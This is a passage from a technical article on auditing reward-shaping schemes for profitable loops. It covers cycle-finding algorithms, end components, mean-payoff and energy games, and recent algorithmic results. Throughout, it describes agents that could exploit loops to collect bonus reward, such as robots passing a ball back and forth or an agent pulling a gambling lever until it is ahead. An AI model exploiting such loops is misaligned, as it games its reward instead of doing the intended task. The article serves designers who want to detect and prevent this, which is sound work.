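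A discounted version of the certificate avoids both errors. If the potentials are 0 in terminal states and satisfy r + γΦ(v) − Φ(u) ≤ 0 on every arrow, then no path from a state s can have a discounted return above Φ(s), by the same cancellation as in the shaping theorem. In the four-state example at γ = 0.95, with the bonus for each step closer, potentials of 11.88 at A, 11.45 at B, 11 at C and 0 at G meet the condition. The direct route from A earns 11.88, so no loop can beat it. At γ = 0.99, circling earns more than the direct route, so every valid potential at A is higher than the direct route's return.

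Finding one profitable loop also doesn't show the designer how many others there are. In the 20 by 20 grid with a bonus of 1 for each move right or down, every loop has as many moves right as left and as many down as up (ignoring attempts to walk into a wall). Half the moves on any loop therefore earn 1, so every loop is profitable, with a mean reward of exactly 0.5 per move.

Loho, Maat and Skomra (2025), in *Cycle Patterns and Mean Payoff Games*, report that few researchers have studied the problem of listing all negative cycles, and that it is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Even given a list of some negative cycles, deciding whether the graph contains another is NP-hard, so the length of the full list is only part of the difficulty.

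Finding the loop with the largest total reward per lap is NP-hard too, as *Bounds on Longest Simple Cycles in Weighted Directed Graphs* (2026) points out. If every arrow gives a reward of 1, the loop with the largest total is the one that visits the most states, and deciding whether a loop can visit all of them is a classic hard problem. Dividing each loop's total by its number of steps gives an easier problem, which Karp's method can solve. An agent that maximises its average reward is maximising this mean rather than the total per lap.

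A designer can remove all profitable loops without listing them by choosing any potential, computing the adjusted rewards, and lowering each reward whose adjusted value is positive until that value is 0. The certificate then holds for the whole graph. In the three-state example, the labels after round 2 were 0, −3 and −2. With these as potentials, only the arrow from R to P has a positive adjusted reward, of 1, so the designer lowers its reward from −1 to −2. With potentials of 0, −2 and −1, the arrow from P to Q has the positive adjusted reward instead, so its reward drops from 3 to 2. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either repair, and neither guarantees policy invariance, so the designer has to decide which reward was the mistake.

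### The fastest algorithms in late 2026

For about 70 years, Bellman–Ford was the fastest known method for graphs whose edge weights can be any real numbers. Jeremy Fineman improved on it in 2024, and several groups then lowered the time bound further. In July 2026, *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues) lowered it to m^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as the graph grows.

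Their algorithm exploits the fact that negative costs make the problem slow to solve. When all costs are zero or more, Dijkstra's algorithm, another classic method, solves it in nearly linear time, and a mixture of the two methods works well when the cheapest paths contain only a few negative arrows. Hair and colleagues add shortcut arrows that reduce the number of negative arrows on a cheapest path by about a third, and repeat this until at most two are left. Along the way, the algorithm either reports a negative cycle or finds potentials that allow it to continue. It makes random choices, which affect how long it takes but not whether its answer is correct.

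When all costs are integers no lower than −W, *Size-Sensitive Padded Decompositions for Faster Deterministic Negative-Weight Shortest Paths* (Duong, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that returns either a negative cycle or the shortest paths in O((m + n log log n) log² n log(nW)) time. The algorithm builds the certificate in stages. It first finds potentials that leave no adjusted cost below −W/2, then keeps halving the limit until it has removed all the negative costs or found a negative cycle that makes this impossible. A randomised algorithm by Li, Mowry and Rao is faster by a factor of log n/log log n.

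A fast test for negative cycles can also be used to find the best cycle mean quickly. If a positive cycle remains after subtracting a guessed value from every reward, the guess was too low. With whole-number rewards, two different cycle means are at least 1/n² apart, so repeatedly halving the range isolates the right one, in about 19 tests for 400 states and rewards between −1 and 1. Bringmann, Cassis and Fischer reached near-linear time for this problem in 2023, so Karp's O(mn) algorithm is no longer the fastest known for whole-number rewards.

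| Method | What it finds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | a positive cycle or a certificate | O(mn) |
| Karp | the largest cycle mean | O(mn) |
| Howard | the largest cycle mean and a certificate | O(m) per round, with no polynomial bound on the rounds known in 2010 |
| Hair and colleagues | a positive cycle or best routes, real rewards | m^(1+o(1)), randomised |
| Duong | a positive cycle or best routes, whole-number rewards | O((m + n log log n) log² n log(nW)) |

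Many other running-time records fell in October 2026, in a wave that Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks them, dates from October 6. The result closest to loop-finding is in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which presents an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. The algorithm finds the shortest paths between all pairs of states in O(n^2.9995) time when the costs are whole numbers of moderate size, the first improvement on n³ by a fixed power of n. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) followed in November with a faster method for real-valued costs. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown that finding all-pairs shortest paths can be improved from n³ by a fixed power of n if and only if finding a negative loop of exactly three steps can. In a graph with arrows between most pairs of states, finding a profitable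 loop of any length takes little more than n² time, while the fastest known general methods for finding one with exactly three steps need almost n³. The autumn's results do not seem to have produced a new bound specifically for cycle means.

These advances make no practical difference for a graph with a few hundred states. They would matter for a graph with a million states and four million arrows, where Bellman–Ford may need four trillion steps.

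### Has anyone audited a shaping scheme this way?

None of the shaping studies discussed so far reports running Bellman–Ford, Karp's algorithm or Howard's on a designer's bonus, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a check. Knox and Stone came close when they searched reward models for positive circuits, but those models were based on feedback people gave by hand.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's calculation for their navigation task covered only shuttling between two neighbouring cells, and the trained agents apparently found a better loop. For any one layout of the grid, a state is the agent's cell and the direction it faces, so there are at most 81 × 4 = 324 states. With three actions in each, there are at most 972 arrows, so Karp's algorithm would need about 315,000 steps to find the loop with the highest average bonus. Such an audit could have shown the designers, before training,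 how much bonus an agent could collect by circling.

The result would be only as accurate as the graph. Suppose pushing against the right-hand wall in the 20 by 20 grid also earned the bonus for a move right. An agent could then collect 1 on every step without moving, twice the average of any other loop. The algorithm would find this loop only if the designer had included an arrow from each cell at the wall back to itself.

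## Loops that depend on chance

Bellman–Ford and the other algorithms for known graphs assume that the agent can follow any arrow it chooses. In a random environment, the agent only picks an action, and the same action may lead along different arrows. A loop in the graph can therefore have a positive total reward even though no agent can keep going round it.

Suppose an agent can either walk to a goal worth 10 or attempt a trick. With probability 0.9, the trick pays 1 and returns the agent to the start. Otherwise the episode ends and the attempt pays nothing. The graph has an arrow with a reward of 1 from the start to itself, which Bellman–Ford would report as a profitable loop. But even with no discounting and no time limit, an agent that never stops attempting the trick collects an average of only x, where

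x = 0.9 × (1 + x),

so x = 9, and the goal is worth more. Doing the trick once and then heading for the goal is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is also less than 10.

The chance of getting back to the start works like a discount factor, because the reward from the kth attempt is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ on average. Raising that chance from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough to make the trick worth 10.1, which is more than the goal.

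### End components

To collect unlimited reward from a loop, the agent has to be able to stay near it forever. An *end component* is a set of states, each with one or more permitted actions, where no permitted action has any chance of taking the agent out of the set. The agent must also be able to get from any state in the set to any other using only permitted actions.

A *strongly connected component*, the corresponding idea for ordinary graphs, is a largest possible set of states in which the arrows lead from every state to every other. Unlike an end component, it need not meet the condition about leaving. In the example, the start and its loop form a strongly connected component but not an end component, because the trick may end the episode. If no transition is random, the agent can stay in a strongly connected component by not choosing the arrows that leave, so every strongly connected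 component that contains a loop is also an end component. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) adds that inside an end component the agent can reach any state from any other with probability 1, despite the random outcomes.

Under any policy, the states and actions that an agent repeats forever form an end component, with probability 1. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) builds on this known result. If the agent takes an action infinitely often, even an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand will eventually happen, so an action that might lead away for good can't recur forever.

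### Finding the maximal ones

An environment may have a huge number of overlapping end components, but a designer needs only the *maximal* ones, which no larger end component contains. Each state belongs to at most one of these. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, describe the standard way to find them:

1. Find the strongly connected components of the graph.
2. In each one, delete every action that might lead out of it.
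3. If this deleted anything, start again with what is left.

The example has six states. P1 and P2 form a loop, P3, P4 and P6 form another, and P5 leads only to itself. An action at P2 leads from the first loop to the second. The only way back is an action at P4 that may land the agent in P5 instead. In the first round, the five states other than P5 are strongly connected, and the algorithm deletes the action at P4 because it can lead out of this set to P5. Without that action, the five states split into the two loops, so the algorithm also deletes the action that leads from P2 to the second loop. The remaining actions cannot take the agent out of either loop or out of P5, and these three sets are the maximal end components. The agent therefore cannot alternate between the two loops forever, although strong connection alone would suggest that it could.

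Every round deletes at least one action, so the algorithm must stop. In 2018 the best known time bound was still the smaller of n² and m^1.5 for n states and m arrows. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time to roughly m, ignoring logarithmic factors, by updating the strongly connected components after each deletion instead of recomputing them.

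This stage depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so rare outcomes matter. If the designer builds the graph from experience, and an action ends the episode once in a thousand tries on average, there is a 61% chance that this outcome won't occur in 500 tries. The designer would then find an end component where there is none.

### The best gain inside a component

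A soccer robot stands at the ball and gets a reward of 2 for kicking it. After a kick, the ball stays at the robot's feet half the time and rolls away half the time. Fetching the ball takes one step and gives a reward of -1. The robot can also stand still at the ball for a reward of 0.5 per step. No action ends the episode, so both states, at the ball and away from it, belong to one end component.

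Karp's algorithm would give a largest cycle mean of 2, from the loop in which the ball never rolls away, but the robot can't choose that loop. On average, each kick leads to half a fetch, so the robot earns 1.5 every 1.5 steps, a gain of 1 per step.

The best gain in an end component is the same from every state, and a designer can compute it by *linear programming*, which finds the numbers that make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the gain g and a potential for each state. The program looks for the smallest g such that, for every state s and permitted action,

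average of [r + Φ(s′)] − g − Φ(s) ≤ 0.

This is the same certificate as for known graphs, except that it averages over the possible next states. The potentials cancel along a run except at its two ends, so no policy can earn a long-run average of more than g per step. For the robot, the smallest value of g is 1, with potentials of 0 at the ball and −2 away from it.

| Action | Average reward | Minus the gain | Average change in potential | Sum |
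|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stand still | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fetch | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

Howard's policy iteration also works here if it averages over the possible next states. If the robot starts by standing still, its gain is 0.5 and its biases are 0 at the ball and −1.5 away from it. Kicking then has a value of 2 − 0.5 + ½ × (−1.5) = 0.75 and standing still has a value of 0, so the method switches to kicking. Computing the gain and biases of each new policy only requires solving linear equations, which Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) write out in full in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. However, Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) note in *Games on Graphs* that the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial on some random processes. Linear programming avoids this problem.

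An agent may be able to reach several components, and chance may affect which one it ends up in. Bertrand and colleagues' textbook handles this by turning long-run averages into probabilities of winning. The designer rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and computes the best gain in each maximal end component. The designer then adds an imaginary action to every state of each component. In a component with a gain of 0.8, this action wins with probability 0.8 and loses otherwise. The highest probability of winning from the start equals the best long-run average, and another linear program finds it. If a door leads to components with gains of 0.8 and 0.2 with equal probability, going through it gives an expected gain of 0.5, so an agent that could settle in a component with a gain of 0.6 would do better to stay there. The whole computation takes polynomial time.

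### When the total is infinite

Baier and colleagues call an end component *pumping* if some policy there makes the agent's running total grow to infinity with probability 1. They prove that such a policy exists exactly when the best gain is positive, and that it needs no memory or randomness. So if a task has no discounting or time limit and the agent can reach a component with positive gain, its expected total has no upper bound, unless trying to get there risks unlimited losses elsewhere. Requiring the agent to finish eventually doesn't prevent this, because it can circle any number of times before it leaves. With discounting, every total is finite and the designer has to compare values, as in a known graph.

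Without discounting, an agent that stays in the component forever loses an unlimited amount of reward if the best gain is negative. The remaining case, a best gain of zero, is harder to settle.

### A fair bet

Suppose an agent can bet as often as it likes, and each bet gives a reward of +1 or -1 with equal probability. It can leave at any time for the goal, which gives no reward. The gain from betting is 0, and the expected total reward from any fixed number of bets is also 0. The bet also passes the linear program's test with g = 0 and all potentials equal.

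Even so, an agent that can see its running total can leave as soon as it is 1 ahead, which happens with probability 1 in a random walk of this kind. It could also wait until it was 10 or 1,000 ahead, which also happens with probability 1, so the expected total has no upper bound even though the gain is zero. Baier and colleagues use a similar example to show that this strategy needs unlimited memory, because the agent has to keep track of losses of any size.

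The profit depends on unlimited time and credit. If the agent can place at most 100 bets, it gets ahead and leaves in 92% of episodes. In the other 8% it finishes 11.6 behind on average, so the overall average is exactly 0. If the episode ends when the agent is 10 behind, it reaches +1 first with probability 10/11, and the average is again 0. Discounting also removes the profit. Each bet adds 0 on average whenever the agent places it, and the discounted losses cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the agent cannot profit on average by waiting for a lucky run.

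A shaping scheme could contain a bet like this, such as the lever that gives a bonus of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Skalse and colleagues' proof that such a bonus is harmless assumes a γ below 1. In an undiscounted task with no time limit, an agent that could see its score and return to the lever could keep pulling it until the agent was ahead. An undiscounted potential-based bonus doesn't allow this on its own, because it sums to zero on every loop, which keeps the running total within fixed bounds.

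The same distinction separates harmless zero-gain components from exploitable ones. Under a fixed policy with zero gain, a set of states that the agent keeps visiting forever can behave in two ways. Either every loop in the set sums to zero, or the running total swings above and below every limit, which Baier and colleagues call *gambling*. A single loop with a positive total shows that the set is gambling. If the agent can still choose actions, one zero-gain policy in a component may follow a harmless loop while another gambles, so checking one policy isn't enough.

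Baier and colleagues' algorithm handles this by removing harmless loops one at a time. It computes the best gain and a policy that achieves it. If the gain is zero and the policy leads to a loop or a set of loops that always sum to zero, every path between two given states in that set has the same total. The algorithm can therefore replace the set with direct moves to one of its states, each with the right total, and move the other actions to that state with adjusted rewards. It then recomputes the best gain. Each replacement removes one state-action pair, so the process ends, either with a component where the total can rise above every limit or with proof that none exists.

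If there is none and the agent can reach the goal from every state, the best expected total reward on the way to the goal is finite, and the algorithm computes it in polynomial time. Earlier methods required all rewards to have the same sign or imposed other conditions on the policies. Shaping schemes often mix bonuses with penalties, so they need the more general result.

### Software and problem sizes

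Probabilistic model checkers are programs that take a description of a random process and compute the probabilities and expected rewards of different outcomes. Bansal and Singh call Storm and PRISM the state of the art and say that finding maximal end components is critical to the performance of both.

Bansal and Singh tested their algorithm in Storm on 368 models from a standard collection, with a limit of 4 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. The programs stored sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. The best earlier algorithm finished 149 models. Bansal and Singh's algorithm, which deletes risky actions during the search for strongly connected components instead of afterwards, finished 19 more and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149. More than half of the models were still too hard to finish within these limits.

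A plain list of possible outcomes can also handle large models. At 16 bytes per outcome, 4 gigabytes hold 250 million outcomes, enough for 25 million states with ten outcomes each. But a process with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, so adding a few details to a model can make it too large to list.

### Linear programming after November 2026

Algorithms have solved linear programs in polynomial time since 1979, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many numbers are in the data. On 20 October 2026, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) still listed finding one as an outstanding open question in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial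 Straight Line Complexity*. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November.

The new algorithm closes a theoretical gap for loops that depend on chance. Strongly polynomial methods already existed for random processes with a fixed discount factor and for deterministic ones with any discount factor, but they did not cover the gain of a general random process. The best gain is the solution of a linear program, so the new algorithm finds it directly. Solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1 can also find the policy with the best gain, but Lu and colleagues cite a proof that the γ required can be exponentially close to 1 even when only one state has random outcomes. They have already adapted part of the algorithm's construction to games with random moves.

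Solving the linear program faster would probably make little practical difference to checking a shaping scheme. Rewards such as 0.05 or 1,000 have few digits, so the older methods already handle them well. The larger obstacles are listing the states and estimating the probabilities, and a faster linear program does not make either easier.

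## Loops that an opponent can interrupt

Chance breaks a loop with a fixed probability, but an opponent can break it whenever that hurts the agent most. A *mean-payoff game* models this as a graph in which each state belongs to one of two players. The owner of the current state chooses the next arrow, the agent receives that arrow's reward, and play continues forever. The agent tries to raise the long-run average reward per step, and the opponent tries to lower it. The *value* of a state is the long-run average when play starts there and both players play as well as possible.

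A value above zero means that the agent can force a profitable loop whatever the opponent does. The opponent can also stand in for a part of the environment whose behavior the designer doesn't know, such as a door that other people open and close. The designer then learns what the agent can guarantee in the worst case.

### Two small games

A robot at a ball (state Ball) earns a reward of 2 for touching it, which rolls the ball to an opponent (state Rival). The opponent can either leave the ball, letting the robot step up to it again, or kick it away (state Away), forcing the robot to fetch it for a reward of −3. The robot can also stand still at the ball for no reward.

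The loop from Ball to Rival and back has a cycle mean of 1, and Karp's algorithm would report it as the best loop in the graph. But the robot can follow this loop only if the opponent cooperates. If the opponent always kicks the ball away, a lap takes three steps and earns 2 − 3 = −1. The robot does better by standing still, so the value of the game is 0.

Now suppose the penalty for fetching the ball is only 1. The opponent can still break up the short loop, but doing so sends the robot round a longer one, where it earns 2 − 1 = 1 per lap. The robot can therefore guarantee an average reward of 1/3 per step.

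The table shows the best average the robot can get against three opponents.

| Cost of fetching | Always leaves the ball | Leaves it half the time | Plays to lower the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

An agent that learns the best response to a particular opponent will earn an average somewhere between the last column and the first, so a positive game value means the loop needs fixing whoever the agent plays against. A value of zero doesn't show that the reward is safe, because in the first game touching the ball is still profitable against an opponent that kicks it away half the time. To rule out profitable loops against every opponent, the designer has to give the agent all the choices, including the opponent's, and run the ordinary test for known graphs.

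The difference matters most when the other player has no reason to lower the agent's bonus. A real soccer opponent, for example, wants to win the match, regardless of the agent's bonus. If two robots train together and both earn a bonus for touching the ball, they may learn to pass it back and forth.

### Why fixed choices suffice

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that each player has an optimal policy that always takes the same arrow from a given state, and that neither player gains by seeing the other's policy first. A player therefore does no better by basing choices on everything that has happened so far.

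The argument uses a shorter game that stops the first time a state repeats. The agent's payoff is the mean reward of the loop just closed. With n states, this game lasts at most n moves, so working backwards from the end gives its value, v. The agent then has a plan that always closes a loop with a mean reward of at least v.

In the endless game, the agent can follow the same plan while keeping a record of the path. Whenever a loop closes, the agent deletes it from the record and continues as if it had never happened. Every move is eventually in a deleted loop except the few still on the record, so the long-run average is at least v. The opponent can use the same method to keep the average at or below v, so v is also the value of the endless game.

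This plan still depends on the record. We can remove that dependence by using discounted games, as Lu and colleagues also do in their algorithm. In these games, a player can choose the arrow with the best sum of its reward and γ times the next state's value, and take that arrow on every visit. There are finitely many pairs of such policies, and one pair remains optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. That pair is also optimal for the long-run average.

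In the first soccer game this point is at γ = 0.816. Above it the robot stands still, but below it the robot touches the ball even though the opponent will kick it away, because the reward of 2 comes at once and the penalty of 3 comes two steps later. A robot with γ = 0.8 would therefore exploit a loop that doesn't show up in the long-run average.

Fixed choices make answers easy to check. The agent's policy is enough to prove that the agent can force an average of at least 1/3. Anyone can check this by deleting the arrows the agent doesn't use and running Karp's algorithm to find the remaining loop with the lowest mean. A policy for the opponent proves in the same way that the agent can't force more. Finding the policies is harder, because a game with 50 choices of two arrows each has 2⁵⁰ combinations.

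### Energy games

An *energy game* tracks a running total instead of an average. One player starts with some credit, each arrow adds to it or subtracts from it, and the player loses if the total ever falls below zero. The question is whether any finite starting credit is enough for the player never to lose.

To find out whether the robot can force a profit, we can track the opponent's balance, which falls by 2 when the robot earns 2 and rises by 3 when the robot loses 3. If the value of the game is zero or less, the opponent has a fixed policy under which no loop earns the robot a net gain. The robot's total then never exceeds what it could earn on a path that repeats no state. Such a path has at most n − 1 arrows, so a starting credit of (n − 1)W, where W is the largest reward or penalty, is enough to keep the opponent's balance from falling below zero. If the value is positive, the robot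 has a policy under which every loop earns a net gain, and repeated loops eventually use up any credit.

An algorithm can find the smallest sufficient credits by starting them all at 0 and raising any that are too low. The credit in a state where the robot moves must cover the choice that requires the most credit, but where the opponent moves, it only has to cover the one that requires the least.

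| Round | Ball, Rival, Away when fetching costs 3 | Ball, Rival, Away when fetching costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1 |

In the first game, the credits settle after one round. The credit at Ball is 2, which is the furthest ahead the robot can ever get. It gets there by touching the ball once and then standing still after fetching it. In the second game, the credit at Ball keeps rising by 1 every three rounds. The limit of (n − 1)W is 4 in this game, so when the credit reaches 5 in round 10, the algorithm can stop and report that the robot can force a profitable loop.

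When the credits settle, they also extend Gallai's certificate to games. With the credits as potentials Φ, the adjusted reward r + Φ(v) − Φ(u) is zero or less on every arrow the robot can choose and on at least one arrow from each of the opponent's states. In the first game, touching the ball has an adjusted reward of 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, standing still has 0, and fetching has −3 + 2 − 0 = −1. Kicking the ball away also has 0, but leaving it has 2, so the opponent has to avoid leaving it.

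If the rewards are whole numbers, each state's credit can rise at most about nW times before it passes the limit. Each rise only requires rechecking the arrows into that state, so the whole computation takes O(mnW) time for m arrows.

### Playing the game for a fixed number of steps

The credits show whether the agent can force a profit but not how large it is. In 1996 Zwick and Paterson published a method that computes the exact value. It works out the total reward the agent can secure from each state in a game of exactly k steps, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To get each total, the method adds the reward for each possible move to the next state's total for k − 1 steps, then takes the largest sum at the agent's states and the smallest at the opponent's.

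| Steps left | Ball | Rival | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These totals are for a fetching penalty of 1. The total at Ball grows by 1 every three steps, so the average per step approaches 1/3. When the penalty is 3, the total at Ball stays at 2 however long the game lasts, because the robot stands still until the last moment and then touches the ball once.

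After k steps, the total differs from k times the value by at most 2nW. If the agent follows its optimal fixed policy, every completed loop has a mean of at least the value, and fewer than n steps lie outside completed loops. The opponent's optimal fixed policy gives the same bound in the other direction. The value is the mean of a loop of at most n steps, so with whole-number rewards it is a fraction with a denominator of at most n. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/n² apart, so about 4n³W rounds are enough to identify the value. For the small game this is 216 rounds, after which the average at Ball is 73/216, or 0.338, and 1/3 is the only candidate close enough.

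Each round checks all m arrows, so the method takes O(mn³W) time. Computer scientists call this bound *pseudopolynomial* because it is polynomial in the size of the graph but also grows with the size of the rewards. One more digit in the largest reward can make the computation ten times as long. The 2023 soccer robot's weights of 0.05 and 1,000 become 1 and 20,000 when scaled to whole numbers. For a graph with 400 states, 1,520 arrows and the same range of rewards, Zwick and Paterson's bound is about 5 trillion rounds. The energy method needs at most about 12 billion checks in total to decide whether the agent can force a profit, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

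### Solving a game by changing its rewards

In 1988, Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan published a different method, which changes the rewards until the solution is obvious. It assigns each state a potential and uses these potentials to adjust the rewards. This doesn't change any loop's total, so the value of the game stays the same.

Raising a state's potential lowers the adjusted reward of every arrow from it to another state and raises the adjusted reward of every arrow to it from another state. The method calculates the best adjusted reward available to the owner of each state, then shifts the potentials of whole groups of states to lower the high rewards and raise the low ones. Sometimes one player can keep play inside a group forever, and no shift can remove the differences between these rewards. The states then have different values, and the method divides the game into parts.

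In the soccer game where fetching gives a reward of −1, the best rewards before shaping are 2 at Ball, 0 at Rival and −1 at Away. Shaping with potentials of 5/3, 0 and 1/3, respectively, makes these rewards equal.

| Move | Whose choice | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the ball | robot | +2 | 1/3 |
| Stand still | robot | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the ball | opponent | 0 | 5/3 |
| Kick it away | opponent | 0 | 1/3 |
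| Fetch it | robot | −1 | 1/3 |

The robot can now earn exactly 1/3 at every step by taking its best immediate reward, and no choice by the opponent can push a step below 1/3. If the opponent also makes its best immediate choice, the robot can't exceed 1/3. The table is therefore a complete proof that the value is 1/3 and that both policies are optimal.

The number of rounds can again grow with W. A later analysis of this method gave a second bound of about m × 2^(n/2) × log W, which is tighter when the rewards are very large but grows exponentially with the number of states.

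### Values without potentials

In a discounted game, the state values are enough to find both players' optimal policies in linear time, because each player can pick an arrow whose reward plus discounted next value equals the value of the current state. Dorfman and Zwick proved that in a mean-payoff game, finding the policies from the values alone, without potentials, is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch.

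The second soccer game shows why the values help so little. All three states have a value of 1/3, so touching the ball and standing still both lead to a state with the right value, even though a robot that stands still forever earns nothing.

For the proof, Dorfman and Zwick turn any game into one in which every value is 0, without solving the original first. They construct a game where every state has the largest value in the original, then a second game with the opposite value, and combine the two into a game whose value is their average. Knowing that all the values are 0 therefore reveals nothing about the original game. They then show that the original can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a program that finds the policies in such games.

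Knowing an optimal policy for one player doesn't make it easy to find one for the other. In the first soccer game, standing still is optimal for the robot. Against a robot that stands still, the opponent loses nothing by leaving the ball, so leaving is a best response. It is not an optimal policy, because the robot could then start touching the ball and earn an average of 1. A designer who trains an opponent against one fixed version of an agent could therefore wrongly conclude that the opponent's policy prevents a loop.

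### From exponential to polynomial time in 2026

Whether or not the agent can force a given average, the answer has a short proof, as the fixed policies show. Problems with short proofs for both answers often turn out to have fast algorithms, but for decades no polynomial-time algorithm was known for these games. In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick still described whether the games can be solved in polynomial time as a major open question. The fastest methods they listed were either pseudopolynomial or randomised, and the running time of the randomised ones grew more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

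The first advance that autumn was to *quasipolynomial* time, in which the exponent in the running time grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. OpenAI's preprint of 25 September gave such an algorithm for mean-payoff games, and another preprint, of 5 October, covered games that also contain random states. Lu and colleagues report the second bound as 2^(O((log L)²)) operations, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the game. Ignoring constants, this is 2¹⁰⁰ operations for a game of 1,024 bits, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an algorithm exponential in L.

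The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists these results as a family of quasipolynomial algorithms and repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". The quasipolynomial bound doesn't depend on these results alone, because Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached one independently in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, using a method that applies to much more than games.

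Soleymani and Farina start from the rule that updates the values of a discounted game. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 1 in any state, they differ by at most γ after an update, so repeated updates converge on the true values. But the number of updates needed is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which can be extremely large when γ has to be very close to 1. They instead keep a range for the value of each state and repeatedly shorten every range by an eighth. Narrowing ranges of length 1 to a millionth takes 104 cuts.

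The hard part is deciding which end of each range to cut. Their algorithm splits the states into those with narrow and those with wide ranges, solves each half separately, and compares the results. The comparison gives hints that are reliable only when a true value lies extremely close to one end. The algorithm combines many hints by majority vote, a technique known in machine learning as boosting, until they are reliable enough to cut the range by an eighth. Halving the number of states at each level keeps the depth of the computation logarithmic, and the exponent of the final bound grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of states.

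Two other October papers started from the observation that the classical methods rarely take exponential time in practice. One such method is Howard's policy iteration, which is adapted to two players by computing the opponent's best response to each new policy. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) analysed variants of it in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. In their analysis, an adversary chooses any graph and any rewards between −1 and 1, and then a small, independent random amount is added to each reward. The running time, averaged over this noise, is polynomial on every graph. Loff and Skomra independently proved a similar result. Their earlier work had covered only games in which every state has the same value, and another group had retracted a claim from 2011.

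A designer could add the noise deliberately to use this result. If the noise changes each reward by at most b, it changes each cycle mean and the value of the game by at most b, so solving the noisy game gives the original value to within b. But the running time may grow as b shrinks, and finding the exact value requires b to be smaller than about 1/(n²W) after the rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The size of the rewards therefore affects the time for an exact answer again, though not for an approximate one. Asadi and colleagues also cite a proof that policy iteration has no such guarantee in random environments, even without an opponent.

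Then, in November, Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games that takes N^(O(2^k)) operations, where N measures the size of the graph and k is the number of random states. When k = 0, the exponent is a constant and the algorithm is strongly polynomial.

The algorithm first solves a discounted version of the game. It keeps a policy for each player and calculates what each policy guarantees. In the second soccer game with γ = 0.9, suppose the robot's policy is to stand still and the opponent's is to leave the ball. Standing still guarantees the robot 0 at Ball. The opponent's policy lets the robot earn 2 on every second step, a discounted total of 10.53. The true value of Ball, 4.39, lies between the two.

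The algorithm then uses the midpoint between the two guarantees in each state as a potential and adds the discounted shaping bonus to the rewards. It computes better policies from the adjusted game, and each round at least halves the largest gap between the guarantees. Halving alone might never reach zero, but every possible gap is a whole-number combination of a limited list of quantities, and Lu and colleagues prove that all such gaps fall into a polynomial number of size ranges. After polynomially many rounds, no smaller positive gap is possible, so the gap must be zero. The algorithm chooses γ close enough to 1 at the start that the resulting policies are also optimal for the long-run average.

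The algorithm handles a random state by replacing it with a terminal state of unknown value x and solving the simpler game with x as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two quantities that involve x, it settles the comparison by solving the simpler game again with a specific number in place of x. This roughly squares the running time for each random state, so the exponent doubles with each one.

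Lu and colleagues give their own proof for the part they adapted from OpenAI's linear programming algorithm. Among November's advances, Kalai lists a broader result, a polynomial-time algorithm for games of this kind with chance moves. He sets no limit on the number of random states. Whether mean-payoff games without chance can be solved in polynomial time is therefore no longer an open question.

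| Method | What it requires | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy credits | whole-number rewards; decides only whether a profit is possible | O(mnW) |
| Zwick and Paterson, 1996 | whole-number rewards | O(mn³W) |
| Soleymani and Farina, October 2026 | a description of finite length | quasipolynomial |
| Asadi and colleagues, October 2026 | random noise on the rewards | polynomial on average |
| Lu and colleagues, November 2026 | no random states | polynomial |

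The table does not rank the algorithms by practical speed. One step of Lu and colleagues' algorithm uses a search whose bound on the number of operations grows as the 60th power of the number of states. Even for the soccer game, which has three states, that power is 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸. The true number of operations may be far smaller, but anyone solving a game today would still use credits, value iteration or policy iteration.

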